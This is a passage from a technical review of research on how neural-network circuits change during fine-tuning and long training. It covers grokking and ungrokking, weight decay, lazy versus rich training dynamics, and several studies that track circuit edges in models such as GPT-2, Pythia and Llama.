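where $k$ takes five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each setting how fast the angle turns. For the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the sum is 5. For an answer that is off by one, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the sum is about −2. The real network doesn't weight the five terms equally, but a weighted sum of this form explains 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

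Nanda and colleagues then followed the circuit through training by deleting the five frequencies from the logits at each stage and measuring the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorizing the pairs without using rotation. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 the ordinary training loss stayed flat while the loss without the frequencies rose, so the network increasingly relied on rotation to answer the same equations. Its loss on unseen pairs stayed high until epochs 9,400 to 14,000, when it dropped suddenly as the weights shrank sharply and the memorized answers faded. They call these phases memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.

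This is reorganization in the strict sense, because an intervention shows that a different computation came to produce the same answers. The new circuit grew gradually for 8,000 epochs before scores on unseen pairs improved, and only the removal of the old one was abrupt. If long fine-tuning followed the same course, the old and new circuits would coexist for most of the run, and neither measuring accuracy nor running the original circuit alone would reveal the new one.

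### Why weight decay might pick a winner

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a reason for the takeover. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by making the right answers' logits larger, and the easiest way to do that is with larger weights. Weight decay pulls the other way. In their notation the total loss is

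$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size (the norm) of the weights, and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. If two circuits both fit the data, the one that produces the same logits from smaller weights is more efficient, and training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other.

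For this replacement to look like grokking, the network must be able to solve the task both by memorizing and by a general method that is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked these conditions in a simulation where two lookup tables stood in for the circuits. The general table never took over when they made it less efficient, and the network generalized immediately when both tables learned equally fast.

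Dataset size matters because a memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit already gets new examples right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each circuit must give the right answer a logit of 10. The general circuit needs a weight norm of 40 for any number of examples, while the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 10 plus 0.02 per example.

| Training examples | Norm, general | Norm, memorizing | Penalty, general | Penalty, memorizing | Cheaper circuit |
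|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 200 | memorizing |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 800 | 450 | memorizing |
| 1,500 | 40 | 40 | 800 | 800 | equal |
| 3,000 | 40 | 70 | 800 | 2,450 | general |

The penalty is half the squared norm, before multiplying by $\alpha$. The two penalties are equal at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size here. With fewer examples, a network that trains for long enough should end up memorizing. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at 1,500 examples. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size wouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

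They tested the theory on the same addition task as Nanda and colleagues. To measure the norm needed for memorizing alone, they trained networks on random answers, which leave nothing else to learn. To measure the norm needed for the general method alone, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from rotation. At a fixed logit, the norm grew with dataset size for memorizing networks and stayed flat for general ones. Results varied widely between runs, and at the extremes some memorizing networks were more efficient than general ones.

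Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six still had middling accuracy on unseen pairs at the end of training, long after fitting the training set. One network with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explains the critical size differently. Its toy network gives each number a position in space and adds the positions. If the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, the network has to arrange the numbers so that both sums land on the same point. With enough such constraints, the numbers must lie evenly spaced along a line, and the network gets unseen sums right. For the numbers 0 to 9, the chance of having enough constraints rises steeply when the training set covers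 about 40% of the addition table. On this account, the critical size is the smallest dataset that determines a good representation, and the size of the weights plays no part. Varma and colleagues object that this doesn't explain networks that only partly generalize. The difference matters for fine-tuning because a pretrained model already has representations of numbers and names. If the dataset served only to determine those representations, a small fine-tuning set would do no harm.

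### Losing a general circuit

Varma and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, and this version is the closest toy model of long fine-tuning on little data. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks added perfectly, then continued training on only 390 to 1,494 of those pairs, with ten runs at each of seven dataset sizes. On the smallest sets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, a result they call ungrokking.

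The network saw no new examples that could push it away from what it knew, as happens in ordinary forgetting, and the general circuit remained correct for every pair in the smaller set. Varma and colleagues argue that the circuit was lost because memorizing so few pairs requires smaller weights than keeping the circuit for rotation. As they had predicted, accuracy changed sharply around a particular dataset size, and the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on that size. They found the same pattern on many other modular-arithmetic and permutation tasks, after 100,000 further updates.

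If the result holds for fine-tuning, a model trained for a very long time on a few hundred examples would replace a general circuit with memorized answers. This reorganization would make the model worse at new examples of the same task, and the training loss would not show the decline.

In the same experiments, networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy on unseen pairs with around 2,000 training examples, while networks that started with the general circuit kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. Training length may explain part of the gap, since they guess that many of the runs from random weights would have generalized fully with more time. Even so, a network evidently needs fewer examples to keep a general circuit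 than to build one, so a critical size measured from scratch probably overestimates how much data fine-tuning needs to preserve the circuit.

Chhabra and colleagues' name-picking result is compatible with this, since their 6,360 sentences may have been enough to make the general circuit more efficient than memorizing.

### When a network's features start to move

Grokking without weight decay remains a problem for the efficiency theory. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularization, but Power and colleagues did observe it. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network generalized late, and its weights grew in the process.

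They attribute the delay to the way large changes in output can come from small changes in weights. A network in the lazy regime behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights $w_0$:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

Here $f(w, x)$ is the output for input $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0, x)$ acts as a fixed set of features of $x$. Training changes how much each feature counts but not the features. In the rich regime the features change too. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network groks when it first fits the training data with its starting features, which work badly on new inputs, and later learns better ones.

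Their main test problem shows why the amount of data matters. The network learns a quadratic function of $D$ inputs, which takes on the order of $D^2$ examples with fixed features but only on the order of $D$ with learned features. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 and 100 examples. With far fewer than 100 examples the network can't generalize, and with far more than 10,000 it generalizes immediately. Between those sizes it can generalize only if it changes its features, so a network that changes them slowly generalizes late.

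Multiplying the network's output by a constant controls how lazy its training is. With a large constant, tiny weight changes alter the output enough to fit the data, so the features hardly move. With a small enough constant, the delay vanished in the quadratic problem, handwritten-digit recognition, and the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

Their most useful experiment for fine-tuning varied how well the starting features suited the task. They ranked possible sets of answers by how easily the network's starting features could express them. The network generalized at once on the easiest set. On the set ranked 70th, it fitted the training data first and generalized later. On the set ranked 100th, it never generalized from the data it had.

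Kumar and colleagues didn't study pretrained models, but their explanation extends naturally to them. Pretraining gives a model good features for many tasks. On a task that suits those features, the model should generalize immediately and not need to reorganize later, which fits what happened with name-picking. A late change is more likely when the pretrained features are poor for the task and the dataset is large enough to teach better ones. On this account, the match between the task and the pretrained model matters more than the number of epochs. Experiments on pretrained models are needed to test whether they do generalize late in such cases.

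Starting features that match the task well can even lead to worse results. In the quadratic problem, networks with worse starting features ended with lower loss on new inputs because they had to learn new features and the others didn't.

The two accounts differ on the risk of ungrokking. In the efficiency theory, weight decay keeps acting on the weights after the network has fitted the data, so it can destroy a general circuit. The lazy-to-rich account gives no reason to expect that. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two. It describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slower phase that moves towards the rich solution, and weight decay can trigger or speed up the slower phase. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the slow phase as a significant reorganization of the learned features, but considers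 it unclear whether weight size causes late generalization or only changes along with it.

### How far fine-tuning is from these experiments

Varma and colleagues trained their addition network with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so each update shrank every weight by 0.1%. A weight changed only by this decay would halve in about 700 updates. With the settings Chhabra and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-2 small on a name-picking task, halving would take about 700,000 updates, or 1,090 epochs on their 6,360 sentences. The addition network finished its cleanup after 14,000 updates. The name-picking run would have needed about 22,000 epochs to apply the same total decay, but it lasted 100.

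The analogy is even weaker for LoRA, because weight decay then acts only on the small added matrices. Shrinking them moves the model back towards its pretrained state, so decay would tend to preserve the old circuits. In ordinary fine-tuning, decay pulls all the weights towards zero, including those that support abilities the fine-tuning data never uses.

These figures matter less if weight decay isn't what drives the change. Grokking may also depend on a bad starting point. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it first appeared. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization, which researchers can avoid by starting the network in the rich regime instead of waiting through a long run. A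 pretrained model starts from a very different point than a network with oversized random weights. Whether it trains in the lazy or the rich regime depends on the task and the learning rate, and the small-network experiments don't settle which applies.

Varma and colleagues also doubt that the switch would be sharp in a language model. Their explanation requires two groups of circuits with none in between. A language model uses many circuits at once for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect these circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. The model might then change through a series of small substitutions, which would be hard to tell from the gradual rewiring that the third view describes.

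Weight decay doesn't always favor replacement. Varma and colleagues discuss work by Singh and colleagues on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern by looking up what followed it earlier in the text. Without weight decay, the network later replaced this ability with answers stored in its weights, but with weight decay the ability stayed strong. Varma and colleagues suspect that weight decay preserved the general circuit because the dataset was large enough.

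Accuracy can rise late in training without a new circuit forming. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports late generalization in a model that only draws a straight boundary between two classes, so it has no circuits to replace. At first, all the training points determine where the boundary lies. Later, the points nearest to it dominate, and if one class has more of them, the boundary shifts the wrong way. The shift stops mattering as the weights grow, but they grow only with the logarithm of training time, so accuracy on new points recovers very late.

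### Whether a grokked circuit carries over to new facts

Some researchers see grokking as a way to give language models abilities they lack. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) adds synthetic training data so that circuits for multi-step questions can form on material from Wikipedia. Answering a typical question means combining two facts, such as that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, to work out when Barack's wife was born. Ordinary transformers often fail at this without writing out the intermediate step. They tend to look facts up in their early layers, and by the time the model has found "Michelle", the later layers can't use it to look up her birth year.

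*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much long training achieves, using a transformer that avoids the problem by applying the same weights at every layer. The training data contained 40,000 invented facts, 2,000 of which never appeared in a two-step question. The test was whether the model could combine those 2,000 facts.

The model fitted the training data after about 100,000 updates. Over the next 200,000, it began to produce the right intermediate name internally for the 2,000 facts, but it reliably turned that name into a final answer only after a million updates. When He and colleagues added training questions that used the 2,000 facts in both the first and the second step, the model reached the same result by the same route within 300,000 updates. They conclude that the route formed early, on the other facts, and that the long training that followed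 brought the isolated facts into it.

If so, grokking in this case extended a circuit rather than replacing one. But the evidence for a shared route is weaker than Nanda and colleagues' evidence for a new one, because He and colleagues didn't remove anything to check that the answer depended on that route. They only decoded the network's intermediate states to see whether they contained the right name.

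When they added only questions that used the 2,000 facts in the second step, the accuracy curve again looked like grokking, but the model no longer reached the right answers through the intermediate name. They call this fake grokking.

He and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts, together with 8,000 old ones and the two-step questions that could be answered from the old facts. If a new fact came first in a question, the model with the real circuit often found the intermediate name and then the answer. If the new fact came second, the model still found the name but not the answer. To get those questions right, it needed either another long period of training or far more examples of the new facts in use. The models with fake grokking memorized the new facts but never learned to combine them with old ones. He and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to transformers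 with separate weights in each layer, which include GPT-2 and Llama.

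## The view that rewiring begins in the first epoch

The accounts of strengthening and of late replacement both focus on long runs and barely cover the first few hundred updates. The 100-epoch name-picking study has no data on them, because its earliest circuit came from a model that had already been through 636 updates. Four other studies extracted circuits repeatedly within a single run, mostly on material the models didn't yet know. All four found that the circuits changed most near the start, but they disagree about what happened afterwards.

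### Arithmetic that the pretrained model got wrong

Wang, Hu and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had found strengthening because they chose tasks their models already did well. They therefore used five kinds of arithmetic problems that Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, mostly got wrong. They held back a fifth of the problems for testing the model and finding its circuits.

| Task | Training examples | Epochs | Updates | Accuracy before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
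|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting, up to 100 | 4,000 | 2 | 250 | 46.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Adding and subtracting, up to 300 | 4,000 | 4 | 500 | 18.3% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Adding and subtracting, up to 500 | 4,000 | 4 | 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% | 63.6% |
| Multiplying and dividing | 1,600 | 2 | 100 | 39.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 4,000 | 4 | 500 | 15.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
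| Least common multiple | 2,000 | 2 | 125 | 18.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 4,000 | 2 | 250 | 32.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The update counts follow from the batch settings, and the LoRA column is for the largest matrices in the main comparison (rank 32). Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, used learning rates between 0.000004 and 0.000008, far below the 0.0003 usual for LoRA. The warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value, took 50 updates, which was half of the run on multiplication and division.

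The researchers extracted a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, each time keeping the 5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. They counted the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit between neighboring checkpoints, then calculated a rate of change for each by dividing the average count per interval by the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit. If an initial circuit of 1,000 edges had 300 edge changes in one interval and 100 in the other, the rate for edges would be 20%. On the three tasks they studied most closely, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The counts were largest in the first interval and shrank as accuracy rose.

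In the published abstract, Wang, Hu and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work that "reported only small circuit additions after fine-tuning". Some of the contrast comes from whether a study counts components or edges. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads has about 410 components and some 230,000 edges, so 5% of the edges is more than 11,000, or nearly 30 per component. Most components would keep at least one edge through a very large change in the circuit, so a stable set of components is weak evidence that the mechanism is stable.

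The change rate can also overstate how far the circuit moved, because it counts every entry and exit. Measurement noise makes edges near the 5% cut-off drop out and then return, and each return trip counts as two changes even though the circuit ends where it began.

Most of the edges that were added or removed were in the middle layers, and most of the new nodes were in the middle and later layers. The early layers hardly changed. The pattern held when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and with two other methods that train few parameters. One of these, IA3, trains even fewer parameters than LoRA and changed the circuits less. The researchers also repeated the addition task on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and the largest model had the highest rates of change. But they compared only three models, each from a different family, so size may not be the reason.

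### New facts about invented people

Arithmetic runs of at most 500 updates can't show whether the changes stay small after shrinking. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed circuits for longer, during continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on new text. They used GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which have between 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

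The new text consisted of 133,408 short biographies of 50,000 people, about 10 million tokens. Four-fifths of the people were invented, and the rest were celebrities with invented details. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times. Each biography gave a birth date, city, university, major and employer. The researchers studied the circuits that complete sentences such as "Liora Shane Driscoll works for the company of". They scored these circuits by Hit@10, the share of cases in which the right answer's first token is among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

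To follow the circuits through training, they used an entropy measure. They divided each edge's importance score $S(e)$ by the total for the circuit, so that the shares $P(e)$ add up to 1, and computed

$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e)$$

Entropy is high when many edges matter about equally and low when a few dominate. With four equally important edges it is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one edge has 85% of the importance and the other three have 5% each, it is 0.59.

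Entropy fell throughout training in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two. Ou and colleagues call the period before the slowdown "formation", when the circuit acquires its important edges, and the period after it "optimization", when those same edges perform better.

The four models seem to differ greatly in speed when measured in epochs, but they also made different numbers of updates per epoch. The token count and batch settings imply roughly 80 updates per epoch for GPT-2 Small, 160 for GPT-2 Medium, 310 for TinyLlama and 625 for Phi-1.5. The turning points therefore come at about 550, 625, 310 and 625 updates, respectively. The last two are upper limits, because a shift during the first epoch would also show up at epoch 1. The learning rates ranged from 0.00004 to 0.001,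 so the similarity may be partly luck, but a shift after several hundred updates describes these runs better than a shift after a given number of epochs.

Entropy measures how unevenly importance is spread across edges, not which edges are important, so a circuit could swap its most important edge for another and keep the same entropy. Ou and colleagues partly address this by comparing the edges of the circuit at each checkpoint with those of the final circuit. The similarity rose steadily, with a slowdown at the same epochs. It has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint whatever the circuit does, so only the slowdown is informative.

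They also ran something close to the test for reorganization. They took the edges of four circuits from GPT-2 Small (before training, just before the shift, just after it, and at the end) and ran each set alone in the model at every stage of training. None of the four improved during formation. All of them improved during optimization, and the two later sets ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. So the connections that were important after the shift support the new facts better than those that were important before it. But even the set from before training improved, so the old edges were of some use to the trained model.

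The mix of attention heads in each circuit also changed. Ou and colleagues sorted the heads by whether they contributed to the answer mainly through the person's name or mainly through the words for the relation, such as "works for". Heads that relied on the name, called mover heads, were almost absent at first and became common during formation, mostly in the middle and later layers, while heads that relied on the relation became rarer. After the shift the proportions settled, and Ou and colleagues infer that later gains came from the lower layers, which were building richer representations of each person.

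In a final experiment on GPT-2 Small, they built a second corpus in the same way, with new facts, and trained the finished model on it for another 10 epochs. They report that the circuits adjusted more than 60% of their edges. Their plot shows Jaccard similarity, so it is unclear what the 60% measures. Replacing 60% of the edges would give a similarity of 0.25, while a similarity of 0.4 would mean that only about 43% were replaced. Either way the change is large, even though the second corpus taught no new kind of task. The model forgot less when they mixed some of the original biographies back in.

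### Two studies from January 2026

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) used real text rather than invented people. They trained three instruction-tuned models with LoRA for ten epochs on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places. They extracted circuits only from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which they trained at a learning rate of 0.0001. Its batch size of two means at least 4,600 updates per epoch, nine times as many as in the longest arithmetic run.

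After every epoch they found the 50,000 most important edges for completing "The name of the current head of state of France is" and the same sentence for 15 other countries. They report that most of the original edges had been replaced after the first epoch. For circuits of equal size, that means a Jaccard similarity below one third. The overlap with the original circuit kept falling through epoch ten.

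They conclude that continued pretraining "does not consolidate updated facts by strengthening a stable set of edges" and that this explains why models learn facts briefly and then lose them. The evidence for this link is weak, because circuit overlap fell while overall recall was flat. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average score on questions about the 100 people and places rose from 30% to 40% by epoch 4 and was still 40% at epochs 6, 8 and 10, although individual facts came and went, with the model losing its recall of five or six of the 100 at each of those checkpoints.

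The circuit test covers only sixteen countries, so a single country changes Hit@10 by about six points. King Charles is the right answer for three of the sixteen. Mousavi and colleagues date the Wikipedia download to 2 January 2025, but the correct answers include the presidents of Poland and Ireland who took office later that year. Unless the date is a misprint, the model could not have learned those answers from the articles.

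In the other study from that month, *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to 1,000 ordinary concepts, such as "dog", and wrote 3,075 facts about them as 92,250 training sentences, about a million tokens. They trained GPT-2 Large on these sentences for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, and repeated the main experiments on two Llama models and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 128 sentences per batch, an epoch was about 720 updates.

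Yao and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 500 concepts. For each one they took the smallest set of top-scoring edges that preserved at least 70% of the full model's performance, so a circuit could grow or shrink during training. They described its shape with four measures from the study of networks:

- Density is the number of edges as a share of the number possible.
- The spread of eigenvector centrality is high when a few hubs dominate the circuit.
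- Global efficiency is high when most pairs of nodes have a short path between them.
- The k-core number describes how deep the densely connected center of the circuit is.

All four measures rose sharply in roughly the first 1.5 epochs (about 1,100 updates), rose slowly after that, and settled after about epoch 5 (3,600 updates). The researchers then trained the model on unrelated biographies to make it forget the concepts. The four measures rose briefly, declined, and settled again.

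Across concepts, density had a rank correlation of 0.45 with how much the model's score for the right answers rose, and 0.46 with how much it later fell. For random graphs with the same number of edges, the correlations were below 0.08. Yao and colleagues also used density to choose which old material to mix into later training. When they replayed 1% of the old material, accuracy on the old facts was 22.5%, compared with 11.8% when the material was chosen at random.

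### Where the four studies disagree

| Study | Model | Updates per epoch | Total updates | Measure of change | When change slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | 50–125 | 100–500 | Edges entering or leaving between checkpoints | Throughout the run |
| Ou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | about 80 | about 2,000 | Entropy, similarity to final circuit | About 550 updates |
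| Yao and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | about 720 | about 7,200 | Shape of the circuit | Mostly by 1,100 updates, fully by 3,600 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | at least 4,600 | at least 46,000 | Similarity to original circuit | Still changing at the end |

The update counts, which are estimates from the published settings, are evidence against treating the first epoch as a natural unit. By the time Mousavi and colleagues extracted their first circuit after training began, their model had received more updates than GPT-2 Large needed for its circuits to settle completely.

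The clearest conflict is between the two 2026 studies. One finds that circuits settle by epoch 5, and the other finds that they drift away from the original for all ten epochs. Part of the conflict comes from the measures, because a circuit's shape, such as its density, can stay the same while its edges change. Yao and colleagues don't report how much a concept's circuit at epoch 5 overlaps with its circuit at epoch 10.

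The training material probably explains some of the difference too. GPT-2 Large was trained on a million tokens of templated sentences that restated each fact about 30 times per epoch, and it had little left to learn after a few epochs. Llama-3.2-1B was trained on thousands of long articles, and its loss was still falling at epoch 10. A circuit may keep changing for as long as the model is learning from the text. That would also fit the arithmetic runs, where the changes shrank as accuracy rose. Mousavi and colleagues also used a much higher learning rate, but they applied it to LoRA's added matrices, so the two rates aren't comparable.

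The results for the biographies and the made-up concepts also conflict in a less obvious way. Falling entropy means that importance is concentrating on fewer edges, so a smaller circuit should be enough to preserve 70% of the model's performance. Yao and colleagues found the opposite, if rising density means that their circuits were taking in more edges. Both could be right if a few edges become much stronger while many weak ones join, as the growing spread of eigenvector centrality in Yao and colleagues' circuits suggests. Nobody has computed both measures on the same run. Until someone does, the findings that the circuit becomes more centralized and that it becomes more redundant describe the two methods as much as the two models.

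### Whether new edges mean new functions

These findings don't yet establish reorganization in the strict sense. Wang, Hu and colleagues found a circuit for each checkpoint and compared the circuits' edges, but they didn't run the original circuit inside the tuned model, which Chhabra and colleagues did for name-picking.

It is also unclear what ability, if any, the original circuit in the arithmetic study supported. The untuned model got only 9.9% of the problems with numbers up to 500 right, so a circuit that faithfully reproduces its behavior there mostly produces wrong answers. If those edges disappear, the model may not have lost any ability. Addition and subtraction up to 100 would make a better test, because the untuned model already solved 46.9% of those problems. One could check whether the old circuit, run alone in the tuned model, still solves the problems the untuned model got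 right.

The strongest evidence in the arithmetic study that the changed edges matter is indirect. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers with the most edge changes. On number sequences this reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random and 83.4% for ordinary LoRA with slightly more parameters. On addition and subtraction up to 300, the figures were 82.7%, 77.5% and 78.4%. On multiplication and division the gain was only half a percentage point. So the edge changes do locate the layers where the model needs to learn, at least on some tasks. But this method might also pick out layers where old connections were getting stronger, because an edge enters the circuit when its score crosses a threshold, even if it did the same job more weakly before.

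Ou and colleagues come closer to showing new functions. Heads in their model changed from reading the relation to reading the name, and the edges found after this shift performed better than the earlier ones when both were tested in the same trained model. But GPT-2 Small had never known these facts, so it had no working circuit to replace, and learning them presumably required connecting its parts differently.

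Two of the results count against this view. The second corpus of biographies tested the same five kinds of fact, yet a large share of the circuits' edges still changed. If circuits for the same task can have such different edges, low overlap is weak evidence of a change in function. And when Mousavi and colleagues ran the original Llama circuit alone inside the later models, it reached its best score in the last epochs, after most of its edges had supposedly been replaced. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that training rewrites the circuitry for recalling facts. A more natural reading is that the old edges still worked and had merely fallen out of the top 50,000.

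Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on one type of fact (such as what things are used for) and then on another (such as what category they belong to). For comparison, they trained it on unrelated biographies and then on the same second type. The two sequences produced different circuits for the second type, and the more the circuits differed, the more training on the first type had helped (a rank correlation of −0.76 over 20 ordered pairs of types). The edges a model ends up with therefore depend on what it learned beforehand as well as on the task.

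Studies have found early change in the measured edges in several models and with several training methods. The change is largest when the model has to learn something it couldn't do. The claim that this change replaces a working mechanism is so far an interpretation. The early-rewiring view and the strengthening view may describe the same events, with one group looking at which edges rank highest and the other at whether the old edges still perform their function.

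### Looking for a second, late change

None of the four studies found a second reorganization while training continued on the same data. The changes kept shrinking in the arithmetic runs, the circuits drew closer to their final form with the biographies, and the concept circuits stabilized. The Llama circuits went on changing, but the overlap declined gradually, without the sudden takeover expected from grokking.

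New data did cause further change. GPT-2 Small's circuits changed again when the second set of biographies was introduced. The concept circuits changed structure when Yao and colleagues switched to unrelated text, and a longer experiment that alternated twice between concepts and biographies gave similar results. A late change in a fine-tuning run is therefore a reason to check whether the mixture of data shifted at that point.

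Only Mousavi and colleagues trained well past the usual length. They trained Llama-3.2-1B for 100 epochs on the main Wikipedia pages for the 100 people and places. Its accuracy on questions about them peaked at 37–38% in epochs 3 to 5, then fell to 20–23%, below the 30% it scored before this training. Its average on two general tests, one of broad knowledge and one of social reasoning, dropped from 50% to under 30% within ten epochs and never recovered. The loss flattened early and did not reflect these changes.

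When a model fits its training text and then gets worse at using it, the decline looks a little like the ungrokking of the addition networks. But general skills declined along with the facts, which suggests broad damage to the model rather than one circuit replacing another. Mousavi and colleagues extracted no circuits from the 100-epoch run, the only run in these four studies where a late replacement had a realistic chance of appearing.

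The arithmetic experiment would be the easiest to extend. Its longest runs had 4 epochs over 4,000 examples, so running fifty times longer would take 200 epochs, or 25,000 updates. That is less than half as many updates as the name-picking model received, and on a task the model has to learn. Researchers would need to find circuits about every ten updates at the start, when most of the change happens, and at increasingly long intervals later.

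Such a run would separate the three views if the researchers saved the circuits from updates 0 and 500 and tested each in every later model, first by running it alone and then by disabling it. If rewiring happens only early, the circuit from update 500 should still do the task at update 25,000, and disabling it should ruin performance. If long training replaces circuits, the model should at some point keep its accuracy without that circuit but need a newer one. If long training only strengthens existing circuits, even the circuit from update 0, run with the tuned weights, should recover much of the accuracy on the easier problems. A matching run of 25,000 updates on a much larger set of different problems would show whether any late change came from the length of training or from repeating the same 4,000 examples. None of the four studies varied these two factors separately.

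## What fine-tuning on a few thousand examples leaves intact

Developers often assume that short instruction tuning, in which a model trains on example requests with good answers, doesn't harm the model's existing abilities, because a few thousand examples can teach it when to use them but are too few to rebuild them. Most of the circuit evidence for this comes from comparing a released base model with a released tuned version, and these comparisons find that the important attention heads stay the same. However, they are weak evidence about small datasets, because the researchers did not control how much tuning the released models received, and it can run to nearly a million examples.

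### An old circuit inside three tuned models

The earliest of these comparisons is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, an entity-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues. Each test question lists seven objects in seven lettered boxes, and the model must name the object in one of the boxes, so random guessing is right 14% of the time. They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, which fall into four groups. The first group gathers information around the first mention of the box. The second, at the box's letter in the question, works out the object's position in the list, and the third carries that position to the end of the sentence. The fourth group, the value fetchers, attends to the object at that position and copies its name.

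To check that these heads carry a position, the researchers ran the model on a second list, with a question about a different slot. They copied the outputs of the second and third groups from this run into the run on the first list. The model then tended to name whatever was in the first list at the slot the second question asked about.

They also ran the same 72 heads inside three tuned descendants of Llama-7B, and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

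| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Original 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, which makes the original circuit look more complete than it is. Arithmetic training raised entity-tracking accuracy by 16 points, but the original heads running alone reproduce only 6 or 7 of them. The rest depends on heads outside the original circuit.

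When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. If they included every one, the node similarity would be 72/175, or 0.41, even though the circuit had lost no heads. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the circuit more than doubled in size but kept its method. This isn't pure amplification, because new components joined, but it isn't replacement either.

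### Copying activations from one model to another

To locate the gain, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching, copying the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama. If Llama's accuracy rises, the copied outputs contain something that Llama's later layers can use but its heads don't produce.

Copying only the value fetchers' outputs into Llama closed the gap between the two models, and copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also helped a good deal. The copying could have failed, because the two models might have encoded positions and objects in incompatible ways. If training had built a new circuit, Llama probably couldn't have used its outputs.

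The method is less precise about where the improvement arose. The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs already reflect any improvement in earlier heads. The gain passes through these heads, but the change that produced it may be upstream. The copied heads also came from the larger circuits of the tuned models, so some of them may have joined the circuit during training. The researchers treated every MLP as part of the circuit without examining any, so the method would miss a reorganization inside them.

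Prakash and colleagues studied finished models, didn't vary the amount of training data, and left the course of training to future work. Their result is good evidence that arithmetic training can improve an unrelated ability without replacing its circuit, but it can't show how much training would leave the circuit intact.

### Believing the prompt or the model's memory

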